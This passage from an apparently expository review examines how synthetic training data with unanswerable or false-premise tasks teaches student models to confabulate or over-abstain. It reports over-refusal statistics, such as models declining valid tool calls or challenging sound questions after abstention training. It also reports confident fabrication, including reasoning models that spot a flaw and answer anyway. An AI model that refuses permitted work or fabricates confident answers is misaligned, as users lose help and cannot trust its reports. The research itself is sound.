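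Solvability also changes over time, because functions can become unavailable. When Guo and colleagues tested ToolBench's functions in early 2024, only 44.4% of calls succeeded, although some failures came from a processing error they later fixed. They used GPT-4 Turbo to simulate the unavailable functions. This works well for a repeatable test, since a model that reports a simulated temperature is still reporting what its tool returned. But the simulator is prompted to produce useful content even if the recorded outputs are mostly error messages, so models tested this way get little practice in reporting that a tool has failed.

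Other papers filtered requests with explicit rules. *AnyTool* (2024) removed ToolBench requests with unspecified phone numbers, vague references such as "my friend" and web addresses that do not exist. *SEAL* (2024), a suite for evaluating tool use, started from 72,783 requests in ToolBench's training data and kept 40,399. It dropped requests if ChatGPT's recorded attempt ended in giving up, called a function that did not exist or contained unreadable arguments. Some of those requests may have been solvable, so the 44% it removed is not a rate of unsolvable requests.

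In *S3-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) tested each question with the kind of tool the student would have. The student learns to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. It is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts instead of supplying responses to copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each question and answers it twice, first from the documents that contain the answer and then from the top 40 results of a simple keyword search engine. The pipeline keeps the question only if the two answers share enough words. This removes questions that the teacher can answer from its own documents but not from the kind of search results the student would get.

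The comparison may let unanswerable questions through. Goel and colleagues prompt Gemini to write "Answer not found in documents" if it finds no answer. If it writes this both times, the answers match perfectly and the question passes unless another rule removes it, and the paper does not describe such a rule.

They also trained a student on unchecked questions, and it did worse than the student trained on questions that passed the check. This comparison comes closer to isolating answerability than the ToolBench experiment did, although the check also removes answerable questions that are too hard for the search engine. However, a student trained only on synthetic questions that passed the check made no progress, and the best results came from mixing these with questions from an existing dataset.

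### Teaching the model to ask or decline

A filter prevents the student from learning bad responses to impossible requests, but does not show it a good response. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) deliberately created impossible requests and paired them with abstentions. OpenAI later pursued a similar aim by disabling tools while training GPT-5.

Ross and colleagues started from existing tool-use examples and had Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, write two variants. For the first, a script chose a required parameter and Mixtral rewrote the request without it, so the correct response is to ask the user for the missing value. For the second, Mixtral wrote a related request that the function could not handle, and the correct response is to say so. Because the request is close to the function's purpose, the mismatch is harder to notice than in, say, a weather question put to a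 customer database.

Their test gives the model four possible responses to each request: answer directly, call a function, ask for more information or say that it cannot answer. The response to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. A direct answer always counts as a confabulation, because the requests need live data, a database or a specialised tool.

When2Call compares three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The first was trained only on ordinary tool-use data, and the second also had the When2Call examples added during fine-tuning. The third had ordinary fine-tuning followed by preference training, in which the model sees a correct and an incorrect response to the same request and learns to favour the correct one. The table shows how often each version chose correctly.

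| Correct response | Ordinary data only | When2Call in fine-tuning | When2Call in preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a function (1,295 requests) | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Ask for the missing detail (1,062) | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Say it cannot answer (1,295) | 17% | 40% | 66% |

The model trained on ordinary data chose to call a function in 69% of cases where a required detail was missing. Fine-tuning on When2Call reduced this to 27%, and preference training reduced it to 24%.

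Both kinds of training also caused over-abstention. When a function call was the right choice, the ordinary model asked a question or declined in 2% of cases. This rose to 11% after fine-tuning on When2Call and 22% after preference training.

Ross and colleagues nevertheless conclude that preference training strikes the better balance, based on a separate benchmark where the model writes its own function calls. Accuracy there was 62.2% with ordinary data, 57.5% with When2Call in fine-tuning and 62.5% with preference training. The two tests' results may differ because the four-option test compares fixed pieces of text, and Ross and colleagues warn that training on When2Call can make a model favour particular phrasings. The 22% could therefore be an overestimate. But over-abstention is probably not just a product of the test format, because a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model lost accuracy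 on the separate benchmark with both methods, falling from 57.9% to 51.7% with fine-tuning and 54.0% with preference training.

In fine-tuning, Ross and colleagues got the best results with two tool-calling examples for every example of asking or declining. They also tried an easier way to produce negative examples, pairing ordinary requests with randomly chosen, unrelated functions. This improved the When2Call score but made the 4-billion-parameter model call functions too rarely.

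Even requests that are made unanswerable on purpose need checking. Ross and colleagues inspected 50 requests for which the correct response was supposed to be "unable to answer", and found that four referred to something the user had never mentioned. Asking what the user meant might have been just as good a response to those four, but the training data would have taught the model to decline.

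## Questions with false premises, which a confident teacher does not reveal

A program can detect a missing city in a tool request by comparing the request with the function's list of required inputs. This check doesn't work for a question with a false premise, because nothing is missing. "Why did Norway abolish its monarchy in 1987?" is grammatical and complete, so finding the fault requires knowing that Norway still has a king. The question is also about reasons, and a model that goes straight to them answers without checking whether the event happened.

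Teachers can create questions with false premises just by following instructions. Suppose a teacher is given the question "In which year did Norway join NATO?", with the answer 1949, and is prompted to write a variation. It changes the country and writes "In which year did Switzerland join NATO?" Switzerland never joined, but it entered a NATO partnership programme in 1996, so the teacher might well answer "1996". If it is then prompted for a harder version, it might write "Which defence minister took Switzerland into NATO, and how did the government win over supporters of neutrality?" To answer that without rejecting the premise, the teacher has to invent a minister and a campaign.

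Researchers make the same substitution on purpose. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes Syn-QA², a test set whose makers swap the names in facts from a public database. One of its questions is "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" Most teachers would notice that false premise, but swapping two European countries gives a much less absurd question.

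### Teachers that know better

A teacher model may accept a false premise even if it can correctly answer a direct question about the relevant fact. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked several models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. text-davinci-003, the model that generated Alpaca's training data, answered that tigers' eggs are bigger. When asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly answered no.

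ChatGPT handled questions like this well in 2022, but newer models still fail when the falsehood is part of a routine task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 false premises, such as a 2024 merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, and checked each by hand. They gave eight models each premise alone, then inside a request that added a background story, an output format and a phrase such as "no disclaimers needed". GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when they appeared alone but only 10.0% inside the requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and the most resistant model, Qwen3.5-Plus, fell from 98.7% to 79.7%.

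The lower figures are close to the worst case, because each premise appeared in up to ten differently worded requests and a model failed if it went along with the premise in any of them. A data pipeline normally sends a task once, so the drop there should be smaller. But pipelines impose formats and length limits, and few of their prompts invite the teacher to object.

### Confidence does not give the false premise away

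If the teacher were less sure of its answers to false-premise questions, a pipeline could discard the uncertain answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, July 2026) tests whether models are less sure, using questions from *CREPE*, a dataset that Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) built from an online forum where people ask for simple explanations. They found false premises in 25% of the questions and wrote down each premise with its correction.

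Wagner drew 500 sound questions and 500 with false premises from the same Reddit forum, so the two groups differ little in style or subject. Five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, answered each question in a few words. Wagner recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer and its uncertainty about the first token.

The results are AUROC scores, which measure how well a signal separates false-premise questions from sound ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false-premise question is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

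| Signal | AUROC, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer, used directly | 0.49–0.58 |
| Classifier trained on the confidence measures | 0.50–0.58 |
| Model asked whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Model asked whether it can answer the question | 0.54–0.66 |
| Model asked whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier that sees only which words the question contains | 0.59 |
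| Classifier trained on the model's hidden state | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

In every model, confidence was at or near chance as a predictor of false premises. A simple program that used only the question's vocabulary did slightly better.

Asking the models directly whether a question rested on a false premise helped only a little. Four of them scored 0.64 to 0.67. The fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, scored below chance because it labeled nearly every question sound. Qwen2.5-7B assigned an average probability of being sound of 93% to sound questions and 84% to false-premise questions.

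The strongest signal came from the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Wagner took the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The best method subtracts the average state for sound questions from the average for false-premise questions and measures how far a new question's state lies in that direction. Its AUROC of 0.78 on *CREPE* is useful but far from reliable. Hidden states scored 0.97 to 0.99 on another benchmark, SelfAware, but its unanswerable questions are often philosophical, and vocabulary alone scored 0.87 there. The *CREPE* result is therefore the better guide to ordinary questions.

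*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found, across ten models and three other datasets, that models' internal states distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones well above chance. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average. Components that favour answering tend to act early in the network, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

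Wagner's five models are much smaller than most current teachers, and larger models may assess themselves better. But among the five, confidence did not become a steadily better predictor as size increased, and it was still close to chance at 14 billion parameters.

### Telling the model to check

Wagner also tried instructing the models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The instruction raised the share of 120 false premises that Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged from 0% to 74%, but the model then also challenged 57% of 120 sound questions. In one case it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

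Using the hidden state to decide which questions get the instruction made Llama more selective. It then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

How often a model's challenges are mistaken depends heavily on how common false premises are. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen read 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13%. At that rate, if a model behaved like Llama under the checking instruction, about five in six of the questions it challenged would be sound. With the hidden-state method, the share would still be about seven in ten.

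A stronger model with web access has the same bias, though it is milder on some material. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen gave models single premises extracted from questions and asked whether each was true. The models tended to reject premises they could not verify. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false premises in Syn-QA² and accepted 76% of the true ones. For questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

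### An audit of a deployed model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audited the model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. The model runs without a server to check its output. The auditors asked it 110 questions with false premises, for example about a property of something that does not exist. It confabulated on 69.1% of them, meaning that it gave a substantive answer and rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. On the rest, it abstained or challenged the premise.

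The model abstained on only 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions, which is a single question. Low over-abstention is normally a good sign, but here the model seems to have answered almost anything that looked like a question of fact. Comparable models did much better on the same false premises:

| Model | Confabulation on false premises | Apple's rate minus this model's |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% | – |
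| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4% | 42.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 56.4 points |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3% | 61.8 points |

Apple's model ran on a laptop in a mode that forces its output into a fixed structure, while the others ran on a hosted service, and this could explain part of the gap. The grader also detected abstentions by matching set phrases, so it may have missed corrections in unusual wording. Neither problem seems likely to explain differences of 40 to 60 points.

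The other three models look far more careful than Llama-3.1-8B did on *CREPE*, where it challenged nothing by default. Wagner's format is one likely reason, since a 24-token answer leaves little room for an objection. The questions also differ. Nonexistent things have unfamiliar names, and models tend to be less confident about those. In a separate test with made-up countries, Wagner found that Gemma 2 2B's confidence separated real countries from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.90. *CREPE* questions contain misconceptions about real things, described in familiar words.

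On factual questions, Apple's model rated its confidence at 98.8 out of 100 on average, and the ratings did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Pandey and colleagues had more success asking each question five times and having the system abstain when the answers disagreed. This cut confident confabulation from 75.0% to 2.6% on a subset of 76 false-premise questions. However, the system then answered only 28% of 103 ordinary factual questions, and the published rates imply that it abstained on about 20 of the 44 it had previously answered correctly.

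### What this implies for filters

None of these studies filtered training data, so applying their results to filters is an inference. For example, a filter might drop the 200 answers with the lowest teacher confidence from a set of 1,000 generated questions, 130 of which have false premises. If the teacher's confidence is no better than chance at identifying false premises, the filter removes about 26 of the 130. That leaves about 104 among the remaining 800 questions, which is still 13%, although the developer may believe that the filter has removed the doubtful ones.

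Comparing several answers should catch many questions about invented things, as it did with Apple's model. It should do worse on shared misconceptions, because a teacher that connects Switzerland and NATO with 1996 could give that year in all five samples.

Checking each premise against the web looks more promising, because a filter can tolerate mistakes that an assistant can't. With Gemini 3 Flash's rates on Syn-QA², the filter would leave about 8 of the 130 faulty questions and 664 of the 870 sound ones, so the faulty share would fall from 13% to about 1%. Losing a quarter of the sound questions matters little when a teacher can write more. But those rates depend on somebody having already extracted the premise to check, and with the rates for cancer questions, only about 270 sound questions would remain. Those would probably be about the best-known facts, which the student least needs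 to learn.

Only developers who run the teacher themselves can use its hidden states to filter out false-premise questions, and the filter can also discard most of the sound ones. Wagner set a threshold intended to let through at most 15% of false-premise questions. On the four models where the threshold passed a statistical check, it kept between 9% and 25% of the sound questions.

### Training on deliberate false premises

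Developers can also include questions with false premises on purpose and pair them with good responses. Hu and colleagues published the first dedicated dataset, FalseQA, in 2023. Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions with obvious false premises, explained what was wrong with each, and then changed as few words as possible to make a sound version. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became the same request about Bill Gates. Since the two versions share nearly all their wording, a student can't tell them apart by style.

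Hu and colleagues found that 256 pairs were enough to teach MACAW, an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, to rebut most false premises. They measured the side effects of this training on a separate set of ordinary science questions. To limit the side effects, they mixed some ordinary questions into the training data, a technique called replay.

| Training data | False premises recognised | Ordinary questions wrongly rebutted | Wording overlap with reference answers, ordinary questions |
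|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0% | 54.5 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 24.2 |
| 256 pairs with replay | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.6 |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.2 |
| 1,187 pairs with replay | 85.6% | 1.4% | 48.6 |

Without replay, the model trained on 256 pairs treated almost a quarter of ordinary questions as trick questions, though this varied widely between runs. Replay nearly eliminated this error but did not fully restore the answers to ordinary questions, whose overlap with the reference answers stayed below the original 54.5 even with the full training set. Some of the lost overlap may be due to a change of style, because the new training answers were sentences written by other people.

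Wang, Shwartz and Gonen repeated the recipe in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B and questions about cancer. The fine-tuned model clearly identified and corrected the false premise in 89% of the test questions that had one, but it also challenged every sound question about cancer. The training data probably explains much of this. Their cancer dataset had no reference answers for sound questions, so they took the sound examples from the science set that Hu and colleagues had used for replay. Every cancer question in the training data therefore had a false premise, so challenging it was always correct. Pairs like those in FalseQA are meant to prevent this problem.

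To build LRV-Instruction, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, used GPT-4 to generate more than 400,000 instructions about images. Some were ordinary, while the misleading ones mentioned objects that were not in the picture, gave real objects the wrong attributes or changed facts such as names and dates. GPT-4 also wrote the responses, and for the misleading instructions about objects, they prompted it to explain what was wrong.

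GPT-4 never saw the photographs. For most images, it worked from written descriptions and coordinates of about 21 regions, so it could label an object as nonexistent when the object was in the photograph but nobody had described it. Ten annotators reviewed 500 examples and judged 91% of the instructions appropriate for the image and 85% of the responses acceptable. The other 15% of responses include other kinds of errors, so the review doesn't show how often GPT-4 denied something that was there.

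Training on the data still helped. On an outside benchmark, the accuracy of one student model, mPLUG-Owl, rose from 55% to 78% on questions where the right answer was no, and from 62% to 69% where it was yes. The misleading instructions can't be credited with all of the gain, because the new dataset replaced the LLaVA data in the model's original training mix and also covers a wider range of tasks.

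Liu and colleagues also varied the ratio of sound to misleading instructions in the training data, with students answering only yes or no. Accuracy on sound instructions was 95% with two sound instructions for each misleading one, 92% with equal numbers, 87% with twice as many misleading ones, and 10% when all the training instructions were misleading. They preferred equal numbers because accuracy on misleading instructions rose with the share of those instructions in training.

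A follow-up, *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024), attributes much of the dataset's effect to its misleading instructions, which teach models to respond "No". *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests how well models handle different kinds of false premise in conversations of up to ten turns, with the false premises starting at the fourth. In that turn, Qwen2.5-VL-7B corrected about 91% of false premises about an object's identity, 61% about its attributes and 24% about its location. One turn later, the rates fell to 83%, 56% and 11%. A dataset made up mainly of questions about absent objects would miss most of the harder cases.

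### Correcting the premise or refusing

A response to a false premise can explain the mistake or decline to answer, and explaining is usually more useful to the person asking. One task in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues is to summarise the speech Einstein gave on accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity. The prize was for the photoelectric effect, but his 1923 Nobel lecture was about relativity. A good response can correct the reason for the prize and still summarise the lecture.

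Correction may also be a better training target than refusal, because a correction has to name the particular error, while a student can learn to repeat a stock refusal without learning when it applies. Hu and colleagues report that, with only 32 pairs, models that learned to write explanations recognised false premises more accurately than models that learned only to label the questions. The grading scale that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen use also favours correction, giving five points for a full correction and three for a refusal or an expression of doubt.

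The main argument for refusal is that a teacher can get the correction wrong. Wagner used software to compare the models' challenges with the corrections in *CREPE*. Llama-3.1-8B gave a matching correction for only 47% of the false-premise questions, and Qwen2.5-7B for 61%. Some mismatches are probably correct but worded differently, while others replace one falsehood with another. Correcting a sound question is worse still. Learning to refuse a question about Neosporin makes a student less helpful, but learning the "correction" also teaches it a false belief about medicine.

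Correction is the better training target when the error is known, as when someone has deliberately altered a sound question and recorded the change. If a filter has only flagged a possible false premise, deleting the question is safer than asking the same teacher to correct it. If such questions must be kept, the student could be trained on responses that identify the unconfirmed claim, such as "I know of no record of Switzerland joining NATO." This shows the user what to check without inventing a replacement fact.

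## Whether students learn to confabulate: controlled fine-tuning experiments

A developer who misses a false premise or an absent attachment leaves a confabulated response in the training data. The student might learn very little from it, perhaps one made-up fact that no user ever asks about. A general habit of answering whenever it has nothing to go on would be much worse. The clearest evidence that such a habit can form comes from experiments with answerable questions whose answers the student did not know.

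### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose an explanation. If a pretrained model already associates a question with its answer, fine-tuning only has to strengthen that association. If there is no association, the prompt is almost useless for predicting the response. The model can still lower its loss on such unfamiliar examples by learning what their responses tend to look like and making the same prediction for all of them. Kang and colleagues call this prediction an intelligent "blind guess". In slightly simplified notation, it is

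$$P_{\text{unf}} = \underset{P}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

*U* is the set of unfamiliar training examples. Each example *i* has a prompt and supervision *s*ᵢ, which is the target response in supervised fine-tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning. *P* is a probability distribution over responses, and ℒ is its loss on one example. The "arg min" picks the distribution with the lowest total loss. The prompt does not appear in ℒ, so the guess is the same for every prompt.

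In supervised fine-tuning, the best guess a student can make without knowing the answer matches how often each response occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose the targets in a four-option test are B half the time and C half the time. A student that gives each letter a probability of 25% has an average loss of ln 4 (about 1.39). If it moves to 50% B and 50% C, the loss falls to ln 2 (about 0.69), although the student has learned nothing about any of the questions. Kang and colleagues predict that it will make the same guess on unfamiliar questions after training.

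The formula can't literally hold for open-ended questions, because a student that ignored the prompt completely might answer "Who designed this bridge?" with a date, while real models answer with a name. For these questions, the guess is better understood as a type of response, such as a short, specific answer with no sign of doubt.

### Exam and trivia questions

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 7B. They measured familiarity before fine-tuning by giving the model each question with a few solved examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, a question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70% (a negative log-probability above 0.36). The model would therefore have got some of the "unfamiliar" questions right.

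They then trained two students on MMLU. For familiar questions, both training sets had targets spread evenly from A to D. For unfamiliar questions, the first student's set kept the even spread, while the second's had only B and C, in equal numbers. Both students favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first student's predictions drifted towards 25% for each letter and the second's towards 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

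The second test used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Kang and colleagues sampled twelve answers to each question from the original model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three students that differed only in which training questions had "I don't know" as the answer.

| Training responses | What the student does as test questions become less familiar |
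|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Gives more and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | Says "I don't know" more and more often |
| "I don't know" for randomly chosen questions, the correct answer for the rest | Says "I don't know" about equally often throughout |

The first result fits Schulman's worry that training on correct but unknown answers teaches a model to make answers up. The third student, the control, is the most relevant to instruction data. It saw exactly as many "I don't know" responses as the second student, but they were unrelated to whether the model could answer the question, and so were its own abstentions. The number of abstentions in a dataset is therefore a poor predictor of whether a student will abstain when it should. Alpaca's haphazard abstentions, for example, may teach a student to decline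 occasionally but not which questions to decline.

### When guessing pays

The same mechanism should work in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the student has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

In one version, abstaining scored 0. Answering had an expected score of 5*p* − 3, so it was worthwhile only if *p*, the chance of being right, exceeded 0.6. A student guessing at random among four options has a *p* of 0.25 and an expected score of −1.75, so it should abstain. In the other version, abstaining scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was better than abstaining whenever the student had any chance of being right, and otherwise no worse.

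As questions became less familiar, the student that could abstain without penalty did so more often, and the one penalized for abstaining guessed at random. Kang and colleagues had first fine-tuned both students to produce a mixture of answers and abstentions. Rewards can't reinforce abstention in a student that never abstains.

On a truly unanswerable task, *p* is zero, and under the second scheme a guess and an abstention both score −3, so the student has no reason to guess. It does have a reason to guess on hard but answerable tasks, and if it cannot tell the two kinds apart, it will guess on both. One remedy is to change the reward. Another is to add unanswerable problems to the training, as *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) does.

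A model that grades responses can also guess when it scores unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained reward models, which score other models' text, to judge the facts in short biographies and plot summaries. They trained one on text written by GPT-3.5 and another on text written by Llama 2 7B, its own base model. The first model's training data often gave high scores to claims it could not check, and it later overrated unfamiliar text. The second model's data gave mostly low scores on subjects unfamiliar to Llama, and it did not overrate such text. When they used these graders to train students, the share of true facts in biographies was 53% with the first grader and 64% with the second, compared with 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The corresponding shares for plot summaries were 54%, 80% and 45%. A developer who trains an answerability filter on a stronger model's work could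 similarly end up with a filter that approves whatever it cannot assess.

### From unknown answers to absent ones

Every question in these experiments had an answer that could be found in a good encyclopedia, so applying the results to unanswerable tasks is an inference. It seems reasonable because the student cannot link the prompt to the response in either case. If anything, the link is weaker when the teacher invented the response, since no amount of pretraining would have taught the student that response.

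There are two reasons for caution, however. First, many unanswerable tasks carry a visible clue, such as a bare web address or the words "Picture Attached". A student might learn to invent a summary only when it sees an address, which would limit the harm to those tasks. Second, the blind guess, or a trained abstention, depends on the question seeming unfamiliar. Wagner's experiments suggest that many false-premise questions seem familiar, because they are about well-known things in ordinary words.

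*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), a recent replication, covers part of this gap. It broke the responses in a set of human-written conversations into individual claims and tested whether the student, Qwen3-4B, could recall each one before fine-tuning. GPT-5 mini wrote five questions about each claim, and the student answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. By this standard, about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge were unknown to the student.

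They then made three training sets from the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 ordinary responses and the same 302 refusals, and only the share of known claims in the ordinary responses differed. After training, they asked each student for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training responses | Biographies refused | Supported claims in the other biographies |
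|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

This experiment resembles Kang's random-label control but uses long responses and a newer model. When the ordinary responses contained only facts the student knew, 302 refusals were enough to make it decline over 40% of the biographies. When half the claims were unknown, the same number of refusals had almost no effect, presumably because the student had also seen many confident statements about things it did not know. Making all the claims unknown changed little further. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset. The average response also had fewer claims in the lower rows, but that difference is unlikely to explain a drop from 214 refusals to 13.

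Becker and colleagues also tested their full method on unanswerable questions, using FalseQA and two sets of questions about invented things. The method deletes unknown claims from the training responses and substitutes a refusal if too little is left. Each set had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so readers can calculate the over-abstention rate from the published precision and recall.

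| Test questions | Unanswerable ones refused: ordinary training → full method | Answerable ones refused: ordinary training → full method |
|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 56.6% → 64.1% | 11.5% → 22.5% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% → 66.3% | 11.7% → 26.5% |
| Real questions with an invented noun | 50.7% → 79.1% | 24.2% → 47.3% |

So what a student learns from unknown facts carries over to questions with no answer, but much better to questions about invented things than to questions with false premises, where the extra mistaken refusals outnumber the extra correct ones. One would expect this if the student had learned to react to unfamiliarity.

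### Removing a few examples

Two ablations, in which researchers retrained a model without part of its data, come closer to the situation of a developer cleaning a dataset.

*Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) examined ClimateGPT, a model that answers climate questions using retrieved passages in its prompt. For many of its training examples, non-experts wrote an answer from web pages, and a program later chose an extract to go with it. The extract often lacked the information the writer had used. In the largest group of these examples, the passages supported only 43% of the claims in the response. This resembles the case of the teacher with a browser, whose student sees the correct ticket prices but not the page they came from.

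Thulke and colleagues removed about 3,300 examples with passages, including some that were well supported, from a total of roughly 78,000 and retrained the model. The share of the model's claims that were supported by its passages rose from 30% to 57%, and from 44% to 58% on a second set of questions. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since it may come from the model's earlier training. The removed examples were only 4% of the data but most of the examples with retrieved passages, so a 4% share spread across all kinds of task might have much less effect.

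The other ablation removed good abstentions. GPT-3.5 wrote the training questions and answers for the audio model in *Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) from written descriptions of sound clips, and about 6.5% of the pairs were unanswerable from those descriptions. The model refused 69.3% of a set of unanswerable test questions when trained with these pairs and 51.9% when trained without them. Training on this small share of abstentions helped, but the model's ability to refuse without it probably came mostly from the underlying language model.

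### Reasoning models and missing premises

The most direct test uses ill-posed problems. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces four sets of them: 50 formulas with undefined variables, 300 school problems that pair the story from one problem with the question from another, 582 GSM8K school mathematics problems with one number deleted, and 58 competition problems with a premise removed. People checked that the altered word problems were unsolvable. The table shows how often some models of the time abstained.

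| Model | Undefined formulas | Mismatched questions | Deleted number | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 98.3% | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 78.0% | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.0% | 88.3% | 24.6% | 5.8% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Fan and colleagues found that on ill-posed problems, such models usually abstained less than ordinary ones and wrote two to four times as much as they did on well-posed problems. OpenAI's o1 is an exception. It has the highest abstention rate in every column, so reasoning at length doesn't by itself rule out abstention.

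In one response, the reasoning model s1.1-32B answered a question that was missing a definition. Asked for the value of "((γ)) + Ξ", it considered mathematical constants, the number of letters in "gamma" and positions in the alphabet. It eventually settled on Greek numerals, in which gamma stands for 3 and xi for 60, and answered 63.

The models' reasoning generally showed signs that something was wrong. In 95.5% of the problems with a deleted number, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning expressed doubt about whether the question could be solved, on average at about the second step, yet the final response abstained in only 16.5%. This makes its output risky as training data, because the full text shows a student model the flaw being pointed out and then overridden, while the final response alone leaves the flaw out.

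Fan and colleagues then tested whether the behaviour passes from teacher to student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 responses from DeepSeek-R1, all to the undefined formulas, and evaluated it on GSM8K problems, both intact and with a number deleted. The student abstained less often than before training. Its responses to both kinds of problem became longer, and they now differed in length between the two kinds, which the original model's had not.

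This experiment comes closest to showing that confabulated responses to ill-posed tasks make a student confabulate more. If R1 responded as it did in the main test, only about three of the 50 training responses were abstentions. The effect also extended to word problems, which look nothing like the formulas. But no comparison student was trained on 50 R1 responses to well-posed formulas, so R1's style of reasoning, rather than the missing definitions, could have caused the change. Training one would take little compute and would largely resolve this question.

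Other students of the same teacher show a similar pattern, but their results don't establish its cause. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tests two models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. They correctly abstained on 16.9% and 21.1% of unanswerable mathematics problems, compared with 47.2% for Qwen3-8B. Combining guidance during generation with a way to stop reasoning early raised the rates to 60.9% and 73.9%, with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems. These students could evidently recognise many of the faults, so they may have learned from R1 to carry on despite a fault rather than lacking the ability to see it.

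### Where the invented details come from

Blind guessing explains why a student answers, but not why it chooses a particular false detail. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) traced some of those details to the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on several instruction datasets and had four experts mark false or unhelpful phrases in the responses. A text search found about 72% of the marked phrases in the instruction data.

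That figure alone proves little, since common phrases appear in any large dataset by chance. The experts read the matching training examples and judged whether one of them had led the model to the phrase. For students trained in the ordinary way, with all parameters free to change, they found such a link for 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen phrases. The source was typically an example about a similar concept. When a user asked for the largest and shortest words in English, one student's answer reused material from two examples, one about the longest basketball tournament and the other about the smallest atom.

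The 87% figure depends on human judgement, and a determined reader can find a resemblance between many pairs of texts. The comparison with LoRA makes the figure more convincing. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, the experts linked only 13.9% of 500 phrases to the training data.

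Kang and colleagues used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, in all their experiments, and their students still learned to guess or abstain according to their training. The two studies suggest that LoRA is enough to teach a student whether to answer, while copying specific details mostly takes full fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues also found that LoRA mainly changes how sentences begin, and the opening words often determine whether a response answers or abstains. A developer who switches to LoRA may therefore prevent the student from copying a teacher's invented ticket prices, but the student may still invent its own.

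Some of the errors came from the length of the training responses. After training on LIMA, a set of 1,000 long and carefully written responses, the student often began with correct facts and then continued with invented ones. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the responses and trained again, and the new student invented less. Training examples can therefore cause confabulation even when the questions are answerable, if the responses are more detailed than the student's knowledge supports.

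### Rival explanations

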